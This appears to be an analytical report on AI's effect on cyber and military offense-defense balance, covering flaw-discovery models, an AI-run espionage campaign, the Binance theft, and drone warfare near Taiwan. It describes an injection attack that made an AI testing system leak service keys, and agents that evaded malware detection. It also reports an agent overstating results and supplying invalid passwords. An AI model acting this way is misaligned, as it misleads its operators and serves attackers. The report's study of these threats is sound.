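| 3 per 10,000 lines | 3,000 | 9% | 4.6 | under 0.001% |
| 3 per 100,000 lines | 300 | 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The last column changes so much because the defender has to fix all five of the attacker's flaws. A defender with a 90% chance of fixing each flaw fixes all five 59% of the time, but one with a 9% chance almost never does.

This calculation assumes that both sides find as many flaws in the cleaner program as in the other one, but rare flaws usually take longer to find. If the same effort finds the same *share* of flaws instead, the defender finds 27 rather than 270, and the chance of a match stays at 9%. The attacker finds an average of 0.5 rather than five, so it again ends up with about half a usable flaw. Reducing the density of flaws helps the defender about equally in both cases, but it makes the defender more likely to find the attacker's flaws only in the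 first.

Older estimates suggest that a match can become less likely as software matures. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes a model, presented by the security researcher Katie Moussouris, in which attackers' and defenders' finds overlapped by 9% in young software but by only 0.8% in mature products. This is probably because both sides soon find the easy flaws, and afterwards each finds different obscure ones. AI tools that find obscure flaws reliably could raise the overlap again.

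### More searching helps attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, used this formula to ask what happens when both sides search harder. If each finds *x* flaws, the attacker can use x(N − x)/N of them. For a program with 300 flaws, the results are:

| Flaws found by each side | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 30 | 27 |
| 75 | 56 |
| 150 | 75 |
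| 225 | 56 |
| 270 | 27 |
| 300 | 0 |

When both sides find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use nearly all of those it finds. More searching by both sides then gives the attacker more usable flaws. But the number of flaws is limited, and the defender can patch any that both sides know about. Once each side has found more than half the flaws, further searching by both removes more from the attacker's stock than it adds. When the defender has found all 300, the attacker has no usable flaws, however much it spends on searching.

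Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border achieves little because the enemy goes round it, while a complete wall is much more than twice as useful. They doubt that missile defence works the same way. If each interceptor has some chance of missing, doubling both the missiles and the interceptors doubles the number of missiles that get through. Interceptors would also get in one another's way long before they formed a solid wall.

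The formula gives only the direction of change, and an attacker may need very few flaws. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, used four previously unknown flaws in Windows. If a defender finds and fixes 90% of the 300 flaws, an attacker who also finds 90% will still have 27 of the remaining 30 to use.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both use similar AI tools, they may find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender. In the extreme case, both run identical searches and find identical flaws, so a defender who starts a month earlier can patch them all first. This is the best argument for giving Mythos to defenders before anyone else. The benefit is smaller if attackers use different tools. Defenders also have to patch the flaws they find, because a known but unpatched flaw is as useful to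 an attacker as any other.

The model also has a fixed number of flaws, whereas real developers keep adding code. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) discusses a more worrying possibility, that flaws could be "dense" in the mathematical sense, in which case defenders could never find them all.

### From patch to installation

In the formulas above, D should include only flaws that users have removed from their computers, because a patch doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that the credit-rating company Moody's had found that even flaws attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch.

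Such delays have been costly before. Lawfare cites an estimate that computer worms, which spread between machines by themselves, caused more than $250 billion in losses (in 2025 dollars) between 1999 and 2004. Several of the worst used flaws in Microsoft software. One of them, SQL Slammer, spread in January 2003 through a flaw Microsoft had patched six months earlier. In 2017, the WannaCry worm used a Windows flaw about two months after Microsoft patched it.

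A patch can help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows them where the flaw was. They can then attack anyone who hasn't updated. AI makes this comparison faster.

Suppose that every 90 days, half of the users who still lack a patch install it. If attackers need 30 days to turn the patch into an exploit, 79% of users are still exposed when the exploit is ready. If AI cuts that time to one day, 99% are. If defenders speed up so that half of the unpatched users install the patch every week, only 5% are exposed after 30 days, but 91% are still exposed after one day. Faster patching therefore protects most users from slow attackers but few from very fast ones, unless updates install themselves within hours.

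Installing patches quickly has its own dangers. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) links them to the rush to patch. An air force has even more reason to be careful, because a bad update to a flight computer could ground a fleet or cause a crash.

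### Old weapons, new code and stolen passwords

Weapon software is among the hardest to patch. A missile or a ship may carry software from a supplier that no longer exists, and technicians may have to test an update for months and then install it by hand on each unit. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that Pentagon testers had found serious flaws in nearly all the weapon systems they tested between 2012 and 2017. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test. AI could find more such flaws in an afternoon, but it wouldn't reduce the backlog of repairs.

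RAND's argument is strongest for software not yet written, but AI also increases the amount of new code. A developer who adds a million lines a year at three flaws per 10,000 lines adds 300 flaws, more than Mozilla removed from Firefox with Mythos. If AI helps that developer write ten times as much code, the number of flaws per line must fall more than tenfold for the yearly total to drop below 300. Checking code with AI before release could reduce it that much, if developers take the time to fix the flaws it finds.

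Many intruders don't need a software flaw. RAND's *Tipping the Cyber Balance* (2026) describes a hack through a remote-access portal that had no multi-factor authentication, so a password was enough to log in. The commentary also lists badly configured systems, users with more access than they need and poor monitoring. The Pentagon's testers didn't need a software flaw either in at least one test, when they guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

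### When defence gains, and whether it is gaining in 2026

Defenders gain if they get the best tools before attackers do, as they did for part of 2026. That advantage won't last long. Anthropic expected many companies to soon develop models as capable as Mythos Preview, and CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* predicts that malicious actors will have such models in the near term.

They also have to fix flaws at least as fast as they and their opponents find them. The public count of disclosed flaws passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025, according to Hendrix and Faler. Microsoft patched a record 622 in its July monthly release. Defenders know about disclosed flaws, so a rising count is partly good news. But Bank of America had to bring in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos had found, and few organisations could do the same.

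The third condition is that the supply of flaws runs down. In November Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, saw signs that the flood of patches prompted by AI had peaked. If people are still searching as hard, that could mean flaws in the Linux kernel are getting scarcer. The radare2 case suggests otherwise, because a second AI tool found 372 flaws after the maintainer had fixed everything the first had found. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, warned the same month that the worst was still to come and that there wouldn't be enough time to patch critical infrastructure.

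Expert assessments differ, partly because they cover different periods. The US National Academies concluded in 2026 that AI would probably favour attackers in the near term by reducing the time and skill needed for an attack, but that investment and cooperation might later shift the advantage to defenders. Aspen Digital, which looked for falls in threats, vulnerabilities and damage across cyberspace, thinks defenders may already be gaining momentum, especially in software security. Garrity adds that attackers have exploited almost none of the flaws found through Project Glasswing. But attackers could still use the thousands that remain unpatched.

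The evidence that AI favours defenders is strongest for software like Firefox, which has a large paid staff and updates itself on most users' computers. The evidence is weak for projects that depend on one volunteer, and there is hardly any public evidence about weapons. Scanning Firefox again with a much better model will be a good test. If the model finds only a handful of new flaws, Mozilla has probably passed the point where more searching helps attackers, but if it finds another 271, the supply of flaws is far larger than anyone has measured.

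## An AI-run espionage campaign and a hijacked AI tool: the case for the attacker

After finding a flaw, an attacker must still break in, map the machines inside, collect passwords and choose which data to take. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered hackers who had given most of this work to an AI *agent*, software that carries out a long series of tasks with little supervision. A victim's own AI can also give attackers a way in. In October 2026 thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using an AI tool that belonged to Binance.

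### The campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the success rate was about 15%.

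Human operators chose the targets. The agents then surveyed each network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operators stepped in at a few points, such as to approve a break-in or decide which data to take. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pattern and pace of the activity, which peaked at several operations a second.

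The disclosure gives two examples of the labour saved. Getting into a network took the agent one to four hours and its operator two to ten minutes. Extracting a database took the agent two to six hours and the operator five to 20 minutes. At those rates, one person could keep about 20 to 25 intrusions going at once.

The agent also made mistakes. It often overstated what it had found, supplied passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

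The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company traced the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims and the authorities. By then the group had probably passed some of its access to other teams. An attacker running a downloadable model on its own computers would have had no AI company watching for misuse.

### Doubts about the disclosure

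Security specialists disagreed about how much of this was new. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would let others look for the same intruder. CyberScoop reported that he also argued attackers could already do such things with existing tools. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement a "marketing stunt". TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could.

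Card had some reason to be suspicious, because Anthropic sells AI to defenders and recommended it to them in the same document. But Anthropic also disclosed that its product made up results, which a company that only wanted to advertise would probably have left out.

Anthropic agrees with Beaumont that the tools were ordinary. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs for testing security, and Anthropic says the new element was how the agent coordinated them. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) later counted 30 known attack techniques in the campaign, but dozens of less dangerous attackers used at least as many. This group stood out because its agent could move from one technique to the next and decide what to do without waiting for a person.

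Tentler's objection looks weaker than it did in 2025. CyberScoop notes that New York University researchers had already used a public version of ChatGPT to build a similar system, which automated large parts of a ransomware attack. Anthropic has since described several unrelated groups that worked in much the same way, and it has published digital traces for some of them. But the estimate of 80 to 90% still rests on Anthropic's own records.

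### How far the method had spread by 2026

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the attacker, the help AI provided and the possible harm. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain some of the rise.

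Most of these attackers used AI for preparation, and about two thirds used it to write malware. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, so an agent that could run a whole intrusion was still unusual in this group. The study covers only one company's banned users whose activity was clear enough to classify, so it can't show how common AI-assisted intrusion is in general.

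Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more advanced operations from December 2025 to August 2026. The company found that the 2025 campaign's method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show what some attackers can do rather than what is typical.

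One Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, many connected with Ukraine. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. A single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. None of the intrusions involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos families, so these cases don't show the limit of what AI could do for an attacker.

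### What AI changes for an attacker

*Skill* matters less than it used to. In the study of 832 accounts, an attacker's technical sophistication correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. The median attacker used AI for 16 techniques, a range that five years earlier might have suggested a well-funded, mature operation.

*Speed* leaves defenders less time to react. In one 2026 case, criminals went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An attack that fast could be over before most staff arrive in the morning.

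AI also cuts the *labour* needed for each attempt, which lets an attacker pursue more *targets*. Let *c* be the cost of one attempt, *p* its chance of success and *v* the value of a success to the attacker. An attempt is worth making if:

pv > c, or p > c / v

Suppose a successful intrusion is worth $100,000. An attempt takes 40 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour if done by hand, or half an hour of human time and $50 of computing with an AI agent. The table compares what a group could do with 400 hours of labour.

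| | By hand | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $4,000 | $100 |
| Success rate needed to break even | 4% | 0.1% |
| Attempts possible in 400 hours | 10 | 800 |
| Average successes if 1% of attempts work | 0.1 | 8 |
| Average profit if 1% of attempts work | −$30,000 | $720,000 |

Targets that were too well protected to be worth attacking by hand become profitable. To make them unprofitable again, defenders would have to cut the attacker's success rate from 1% to below 0.1%.

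The agent's mistakes hardly change this result. Suppose it reports ten break-ins in every 100 attempts, but only one is real, and each report takes an hour to check. Checking adds $10 to the cost of each attempt and raises the break-even success rate only from 0.1% to 0.11%.

Real costs are very uncertain. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* cites cost estimates for offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million. The example also assumes 800 worthwhile targets, which a criminal looking for any poorly defended company is more likely to find than a spy who wants the plans for a particular missile.

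### The Binance theft

The hackers spent five months preparing the theft from Binance. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) carries a Reuters summary of Binance's own investigation, and the loss in its title is in Singapore dollars. In June an engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets, the systems that store and trade its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed his passwords. But the hackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with, according to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026).

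In September the hackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including one with the supposed head of a company that didn't exist, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems.

On 29 October they moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets within four minutes, then took bitcoin and other currencies. Binance received an alert and suspended withdrawals, but this didn't stop every transfer. It had to devise new procedures to cancel the hackers' permissions, and the last transfer came nearly four hours after the first. By 3 November about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted.

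The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft, as Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. American officials have linked the same hacking campaign to earlier thefts that raised money for the North Korean government. North Korea denies responsibility.

Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If each was a separate attempt at a similar theft, the attackers succeeded once in 58 tries, or 1.7% of the time. Even after subtracting the frozen money, the one success brought in an average of about $59 million for each of the 58 attempts. With thefts that large, hackers can profit at a very low success rate even if they do all the work by hand.

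This also makes the theft weak evidence that AI helps attackers do their own work. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, said that every step apart from the internal AI tool was conventional and "none of it required a model". He said the new element was the victim's having AI.

### AI tools as a way in

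None of these accounts explains what the Binance tool did or how the hackers used it, and nothing in them suggests it was a security tool. But a defensive AI agent could be just as useful to an intruder. It needs access to many machines to check code, read logs and install patches, and whoever takes control of it gains that access.

In the earlier example, a network has three barriers, each of which stops half of the intruders who reach it, so one attempt in eight succeeds. If an intruder can use a defensive AI agent to skip one barrier, one attempt in four succeeds. The agent therefore has to catch half of the intruders who would otherwise get through just to make up for the risk it adds. A well-designed agent might do much better, especially if it can read everything but needs a person's approval to change anything.

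Binance had invested heavily in defensive AI before the theft. In May it said it had introduced about two dozen AI security features and prevented $10.5 billion in losses, according to The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* (2026). Those features were meant to protect customers from scams, so the theft doesn't prove they failed. Binance has also estimated that AI is twice as good at exploitation as at detection. It is responding to the theft in part by spending more on AI-enabled detection.

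Other attackers have deliberately targeted AI systems. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, a Russian-speaking criminal fed malicious instructions to an AI company's automated testing system, which then exposed the keys to several commercial AI services. The criminal tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days. He or she was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed.

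An attacker can sell stolen keys or use them to run AI agents at the victim's expense, and the agents' activity appears to come from the victim. Another group used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Military AI systems could be even more valuable targets. An intruder who could read Maven's map would learn what American forces had found and missed, and one who could change it could hide a launcher without building decoys.

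### Stealing secrets and disabling a battle network

Most of the public evidence for an attacker's advantage comes from theft and espionage. A thief who finds one company too hard to break into can try another, or try again the next day. But a commander who wants an enemy's air-defence network to fail just as the first missiles arrive needs the attack to work against that particular network at that hour.

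The attackers therefore need to gain access long before they use it, and they can lose it at any time. An administrator may change a password, replace a computer or notice something odd. Suppose an attacker has entered five military networks and has a 5% chance each month of losing access to each one. The table shows the attacker's access after a year.

| Monthly chance of losing each network | Chance of still being in at least one | Chance of still being in all five |
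|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 5% |
| 1% | over 99.9% | 55% |

A spy who needs information from only one of the five networks will almost certainly get some, but a commander whose plan requires all five to fail together has a one in 20 chance. In practice, losing access to one network may make losing the others more likely, because defenders who find an intruder in one will probably search the rest.

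AI could improve the commander's odds. The Russian group's agents rewrote malware whenever a security product recognised it, and that kind of work might reduce the monthly risk from 5% to 1%. AI could also make it easier to prepare a second way into each network. If each network has two independent routes, each with a 5% monthly risk of being lost, the chance of still being in all five networks rises from 5% to 31%.

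But extra break-in attempts make secrecy harder. If each attempt has a 2% chance of alerting the defender, there is an 82% chance that ten attempts all go unnoticed, while 800 are practically certain to raise an alarm. Criminals can accept that, because they lose only one target when a company catches them. A military that is caught may lose access that took years to build, and may reveal that it is preparing for war.

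*Reliability* is the hardest requirement for an agent that invents results. A spy who receives a false report of a stolen password loses a few minutes checking it. If an agent wrongly reports that it can switch off a radar, pilots may fly into a working air defence. The attackers can't fully test the attack in advance without revealing it. They can rehearse on a copy, as the Chinese-speaking group did when it tested its code on security products in a laboratory, but they first have to learn how the enemy has set up its equipment.

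*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* draws on a list of 48 propositions about cyber conflict by Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog. The list includes the claims that cyber capabilities are short-lived, that their effects are hard to predict and that states are likely to use them as first-strike weapons. The last partly follows from the others, since an attacker who waits may lose its access. The Binance theft also suggests what surprise can achieve, because the defenders knew that something was wrong but still needed hours to stop it. If an air-defence network failed for four hours, an attacker would have time for a large air raid but would need other weapons for the rest of the war.

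Espionage can help an army even if it never leads to such an attack. The Russian group stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the design, components and suppliers. An army with that information could look for ways to fool the drone or interrupt its production. The group also gained access to live video from private cameras, which could help an army find hidden forces.

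### When attackers gain, and for how long

Attackers gain most when they can try many targets and a failed attempt does them little harm. They also benefit if they can run capable models where no AI company will notice, either on their own computers or with stolen keys. They do better when a defender's staff can be tricked into running unknown software, when its passwords give wide access, and when it connects an AI tool to important systems without limiting what the tool can do.

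Some of these weaknesses are easy to fix. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. He also wants companies to promise not to punish employees who report running something suspicious while looking for another job, because they otherwise have a reason to keep quiet.

In war, cyberattackers gain an advantage mainly in the opening hours, and only if they have gained access beforehand and kept it secret. Cheap AI agents help with this preparation but do less to ensure that the attack succeeds. This fits the record so far, in which cyberattacks have had modest military effects but their value for collecting information may have been underestimated.

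Forecasts of how long AI will favour attackers are vague. The National Academies expect attackers to have the advantage in the near term, while RAND expects defenders to gain in the long run and uses a horizon of 10 to 20 years. Attackers have adapted quickly. By spring 2026, lone individuals were using the method that Anthropic had attributed to a state-sponsored group in November 2025. The attackers' advantage will probably last longer against weapons and old industrial equipment, which are slow to patch, than against browsers that update themselves. It could also last longer in organisations that add AI tools faster than they can secure them.

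## Crossing the Taiwan Strait: how the competitions combine in one campaign

Shutting down an enemy's air-defence network for a few hours achieves little unless aircraft, missiles or ships are ready to take advantage. The competitions depend on one another in this way, so a side that does better in most of them can still lose the war. A possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan shows how this might happen. China claims the self-governing island and has not ruled out taking it by force, and the United States might help to defend it.

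### Five stages of an invasion

An invasion would have roughly five stages, and each depends on a different mix of competitions.

| Stage | What the invader must do | What the defender must do | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-up | Gather ships and troops in ports | Notice and mobilise in time | Finding |
| Opening strikes | Destroy missile launchers, airfields and command posts | Keep enough of them hidden or working | Hiding, working networks |
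| Crossing | Bring the fleet across the Strait | Find the landing ships and hit them | Mass, decoys |
| Landing | Put troops ashore and seize a port | Strike the beaches before the troops spread out | Mass, working networks |
| Supply | Keep ships sailing for weeks | Keep sinking them | Mass |

Suppose the invader has an 80% chance of success at each of five stages. The chance that it succeeds at all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Now suppose AI-assisted targeting raises its chance in the opening strikes to 90%, and better coordination does the same for the landing, but the defender's drones cut its chance in the crossing to 60%. The overall chance is then 31%, almost the same as before, even though the invader's odds improved at two stages and worsened at only one.

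The stages affect one another. A missile launcher that survives the opening strikes can fire at ships during the crossing, so a defender who hides well at the start has more weapons later.

### Bases and sorties

Distance affects how many aircraft each side can keep in the fight. Suppose nearby bases gave China a sortie advantage of 2.7 to 1 near its coast and 1.4 to 1 farther out.

Such ratios arise because aircraft based farther away spend more of each day in transit. An aircraft flying at 900 km/h from Guam, an American island about 2,750 km from Taiwan, spends six hours travelling there and back. One from a Chinese base 250 km away spends little more than half an hour. If each spends an hour over the Strait and three hours on the ground between flights, the Chinese aircraft can fly 5.3 sorties a day and the American one 2.4. Human crews could not keep up five sorties a day but software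 could, so removing the pilot might increase the advantage of whichever side is closer.

The sortie ratio changes the case for cheap drones. In the earlier comparison, a J-20 cost 4.7 times as much as a Valkyrie-like drone and was nine times as lethal. By the square law, three drones in the air could therefore match one J-20. If each Chinese aircraft flies *g* times as many sorties as each drone, the United States needs 3*g* drones for every J-20.

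| China's sortie advantage (g) | American drones needed per J-20 | Cost compared with a J-20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 64% |
| 1.4 to 1 | 4.2 | 89% |
| 2.7 to 1 | 8.1 | 172% |

The drones are the cheaper choice only while China's advantage is below about 1.6 to 1. With these assumed ratios, RAND's argument for mass works for the United States far from the Chinese coast but fails near it, at least for drones that share the fighters' bases. China can also buy cheap drones, and would get more sorties from each.

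Better aircraft could make up the difference instead. With the same ratios and equal fleets, American fighters would need to be about 7.3 times as lethal as Chinese ones near the coast, but only twice as lethal farther out.

### Drones that need no runway

A drone that takes off from a rail or a truck could operate from islands much closer to Taiwan. Yonaguni, Japan's westernmost island, is about 110 km away. If such bases removed a Chinese sortie advantage of 2.7 to 1, the American cost of matching each J-20 would fall by almost two thirds.

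Time on the ground might use up that gain. A Valkyrie comes down by parachute, and a crew has to collect it, check it and put it back on its launcher. If that takes eight hours instead of three, a drone based on Yonaguni would fly 2.6 sorties a day, hardly more than an aircraft based on Guam.

Combat losses also affect how many drones an air force needs. CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, used a simple sortie model to study American drones during an invasion in the early to mid-2030s. It varied their missions, patrol areas and bases, and examined how losses would affect the fleet's size and cost. If a drone flies twice a day and has a 5% chance of being lost on each flight, only 49% of the fleet is left after a week. An air force that needs 300 drones on the eighth day must start with more than 600.

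The strongest reason to do without runways is that missiles can close them. The Hudson Institute, another think tank, warns that the US Air Force could lose to China even if it got more money for the same aircraft. It proposes "Edge Force" units that would stay in the region, need no runways, and find and attack aircraft and ships.

But these units would have to hide. Although their launchers could move, their fuel and missiles would arrive by sea or air at small islands under close Chinese surveillance. The US Air Force already plans to scatter its crewed aircraft among many airfields, and Ukraine has protected its F-16s partly by landing them at different bases from the ones they left.

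Daryl Press, the political scientist who studied the hunt for Scuds, and his co-author Anderson conclude, according to FlightGlobal, that relying on scattered aircraft would leave Washington to choose between risking a catastrophic defeat and attacking the surveillance systems that let China find them. Attacking those systems would mean direct conflict with China, perhaps after only a minor clash. A shortage of runways therefore makes the United States depend on hiding its aircraft, and keeping them hidden could require it to escalate.

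### The plan to fill the Strait with drones

In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the region, told the *Washington Post* that he wanted to turn the Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". Large numbers of drones in the air, on the water and below it would attack the invasion fleet for about a month, giving other American forces time to arrive.

The plan suits the defender because landing ships are slow and must make repeated crossings. The Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a ship travelling at 15 knots needs nearly five hours to cross. If drones put 10% of the ships at sea out of action every hour, a ship has a 61% chance of surviving one crossing but less than a 1% chance of surviving ten. The invader might get its first wave ashore and then be unable to supply it.

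At 1,000 drones a day, the defenders would use 30,000 in a month. Ukraine's forces received more than 8,000 FPV drones a day in 2025, but the United States has struggled to buy longer-range types in quantity. Its Replicator programme, which began in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years but reportedly delivered hundreds.

The Pentagon's later Drone Dominance effort focuses on small, cheap attack drones. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) argue that large numbers of cheap, adaptable systems could let the United States deter or defeat an opponent that has larger forces. Short-range drones could help in the Strait only if they were already on Taiwan or on nearby ships when the war began, since resupplying an island under attack would be very difficult.

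For this reason, the Hudson Institute proposes a separate "hedge force" made up mostly of uncrewed systems. It would stay near Taiwan only to slow or stop a Chinese assault, so that the rest of the Air Force could prepare for other wars.

China might blockade Taiwan instead of invading. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers a blockade China's most likely strategy and doubts that Washington would use fully autonomous weapons against one. Leaders would worry about escalation and about AI models whose decisions they could not explain, so they would probably limit such systems to collecting intelligence or laying advanced mines. A stock of 30,000 attack drones would be of little use against a blockade if neither side wanted to fire first.

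### China's own drones

China has many of the same options and a larger industrial base. The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's small commercial drones. China's armed forces have also converted some of their retired J-6 fighters, a 1950s design, into uncrewed aircraft. Taiwan could use up air-defence missiles on these before better aircraft arrive, much as Ukraine uses up ammunition on Russia's decoy drones.

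In *Learning Without Bleeding* (2026), Lee and Bondar describe how Chinese analysts identify what works at the front in Ukraine, and how China's armed forces turn it into training, purchases, new hardware and changes to their units. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls this the most systematic effort by any outside power to learn from the war, but one with limits, because China isn't fighting in it. Chinese crews have no experience of keeping drones flying while an enemy changes its jammers every few weeks.

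American defences against such drones are weak. CNAS (2025) found that the Pentagon had invested in these defences for nearly a decade, but on too small a scale and with too little urgency. If Chinese drones can reach the islands from which American drones fly, China could use large numbers of cheap drones to attack the bases that the United States needs to launch its own.

### What wargames and simulations have found

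For *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), CSIS ran a wargame 24 times, simulating a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026 with the weapons each side would probably have by then. In most runs Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the invasion, but they lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of people. Most of the lost American aircraft were destroyed on the ground by Chinese missiles, which supports the case for drones that need no runway.

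CSIS's *Lights Out?* (2025) used 26 war games to examine the other possibility, a blockade. It concluded that a blockade would be damaging and risky for China, because both sides would come under pressure to escalate.

CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) focused on drones. It combined studies of earlier wars with a tabletop exercise, in which players discuss their moves and experts judge the results. CNAS found that drones would be critical to several American missions but that geography put the United States at a significant disadvantage. American forces would need drones with long range and endurance, which usually cost more.

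Simulations by RAND and the US Air Force gave a more optimistic result. According to TWZ, a defence news site, the RAND analyst David Ochmanek said the simulations favoured large numbers of small, cheap drones that share data and operate as autonomous swarms.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The simulations show what many cheap drones could do once they were over the Strait, while the CNAS exercise shows how expensive it would be to get them there. If longer range doubles a drone's price, a J-20 costs only about 2.4 times as much as a drone, down from 4.7 times, and the three drones that match one J-20 cost more than the fighter.

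None of these games can predict the result of a war. The players and designers have to assume how often a missile hits or how well jamming works, because the real values are secret or unknown. Games are better for finding needs that planners have overlooked, such as fuel on a small island.

### Taking ground and holding it

Cheap sensors and accurate weapons seem to favour the defender. An attacker has to move, which makes it easier to see, and has traditionally had to concentrate a large force in one place. Davis (2025) argues that cheap drones undermine this principle and expects drone production to accelerate. *Achieving Breakthrough* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drone units have quickly defeated front-line NATO armoured units in exercises.

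Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, agrees that massing forces has become deadly but argues that drone swarms can restore the offence if commanders have a clear concept for using them. The report applies the idea to Kaliningrad (a Russian territory on the Baltic), the Baltic states and the South China Sea. Jensen has long favoured swarms, and admitted to being a "shameless swarming enthusiast" in *Operational Art for the Replicator Initiative* (2023).

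Timing is one reason a swarm might help an attacker. Suppose a defended position can shoot down ten drones a minute. It can stop 30 drones that arrive over three minutes, but if all 30 arrive in the same minute, 20 get through. The drones can approach from many directions and come together only at the position, so they don't form a large, slow target like a tank column.

An attacker can also choose where to strike. Suppose each side has 1,000 drones and the defender spreads its own evenly along ten sectors of a front. An attacker that sends 600 at one sector outnumbers the defenders there by six to one. If drones from the two neighbouring sectors can help, the advantage drops to two to one. If the defender's drones can reach every sector, the attacker is outnumbered. An attacker therefore gains more from a surprise concentration when the defender's drones have a short range. Taiwan is less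 than 400 km long, so drones with a 400 km range could defend any beach from anywhere on the island.

Dougherty doubts that more firepower will restore movement. US military leaders plan to use masses of drones to clear a path for armoured vehicles. Dougherty compares this to the First World War, when armies followed the maxim that the artillery conquers and the infantry occupies, and tried to break through trenches with ever larger bombardments. He thinks this made the armies' situation worse. Long bombardments also warned the enemy where the attack would come and tore up the ground the infantry had to cross.

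Dougherty wants armies to change the vehicles instead. Combat units could also move through the *air littoral*, the low airspace where small drones fly. Dougherty suggests thinking of the machines that carry them as ground vehicles that don't touch the ground. These machines could go round an enemy position or get behind it, as tanks and cavalry once did.

The benefit would come largely from speed. Suppose an attacker must cross 20 km under drone attack and each unit has a 50% chance of surviving each hour. Infantry walking at 5 km/h have a 6% chance of getting across, a vehicle moving at 20 km/h has a 50% chance and a robot flying at 100 km/h has an 87% chance. The comparison favours the robot because it assumes all three are equally hard to hit and destroy, whereas a flying machine can't carry much armour and interceptor drones are designed to catch it.

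Holding the ground is harder. A small electric drone must land or change its battery after a short flight, and infantry can destroy it while it is stationary. Ukraine still needed soldiers to occupy the ground it regained in 2026, and nobody has yet shown that robots could do this alone.

Others expect the answer to come from tactics. *The Illusion of the Drone Dome* (Rivero, 2026) argues that force employment (how armies use their troops and weapons), rather than technology, will restore manoeuvre. *March Separately, Strike Combined* (Noorman, 2026) begins with the German tanks that crossed the Ardennes in May 1940, through woods the French thought impassable. Drones would probably spot such a column today, but an army could send small groups along many routes and bring them together just before the attack.

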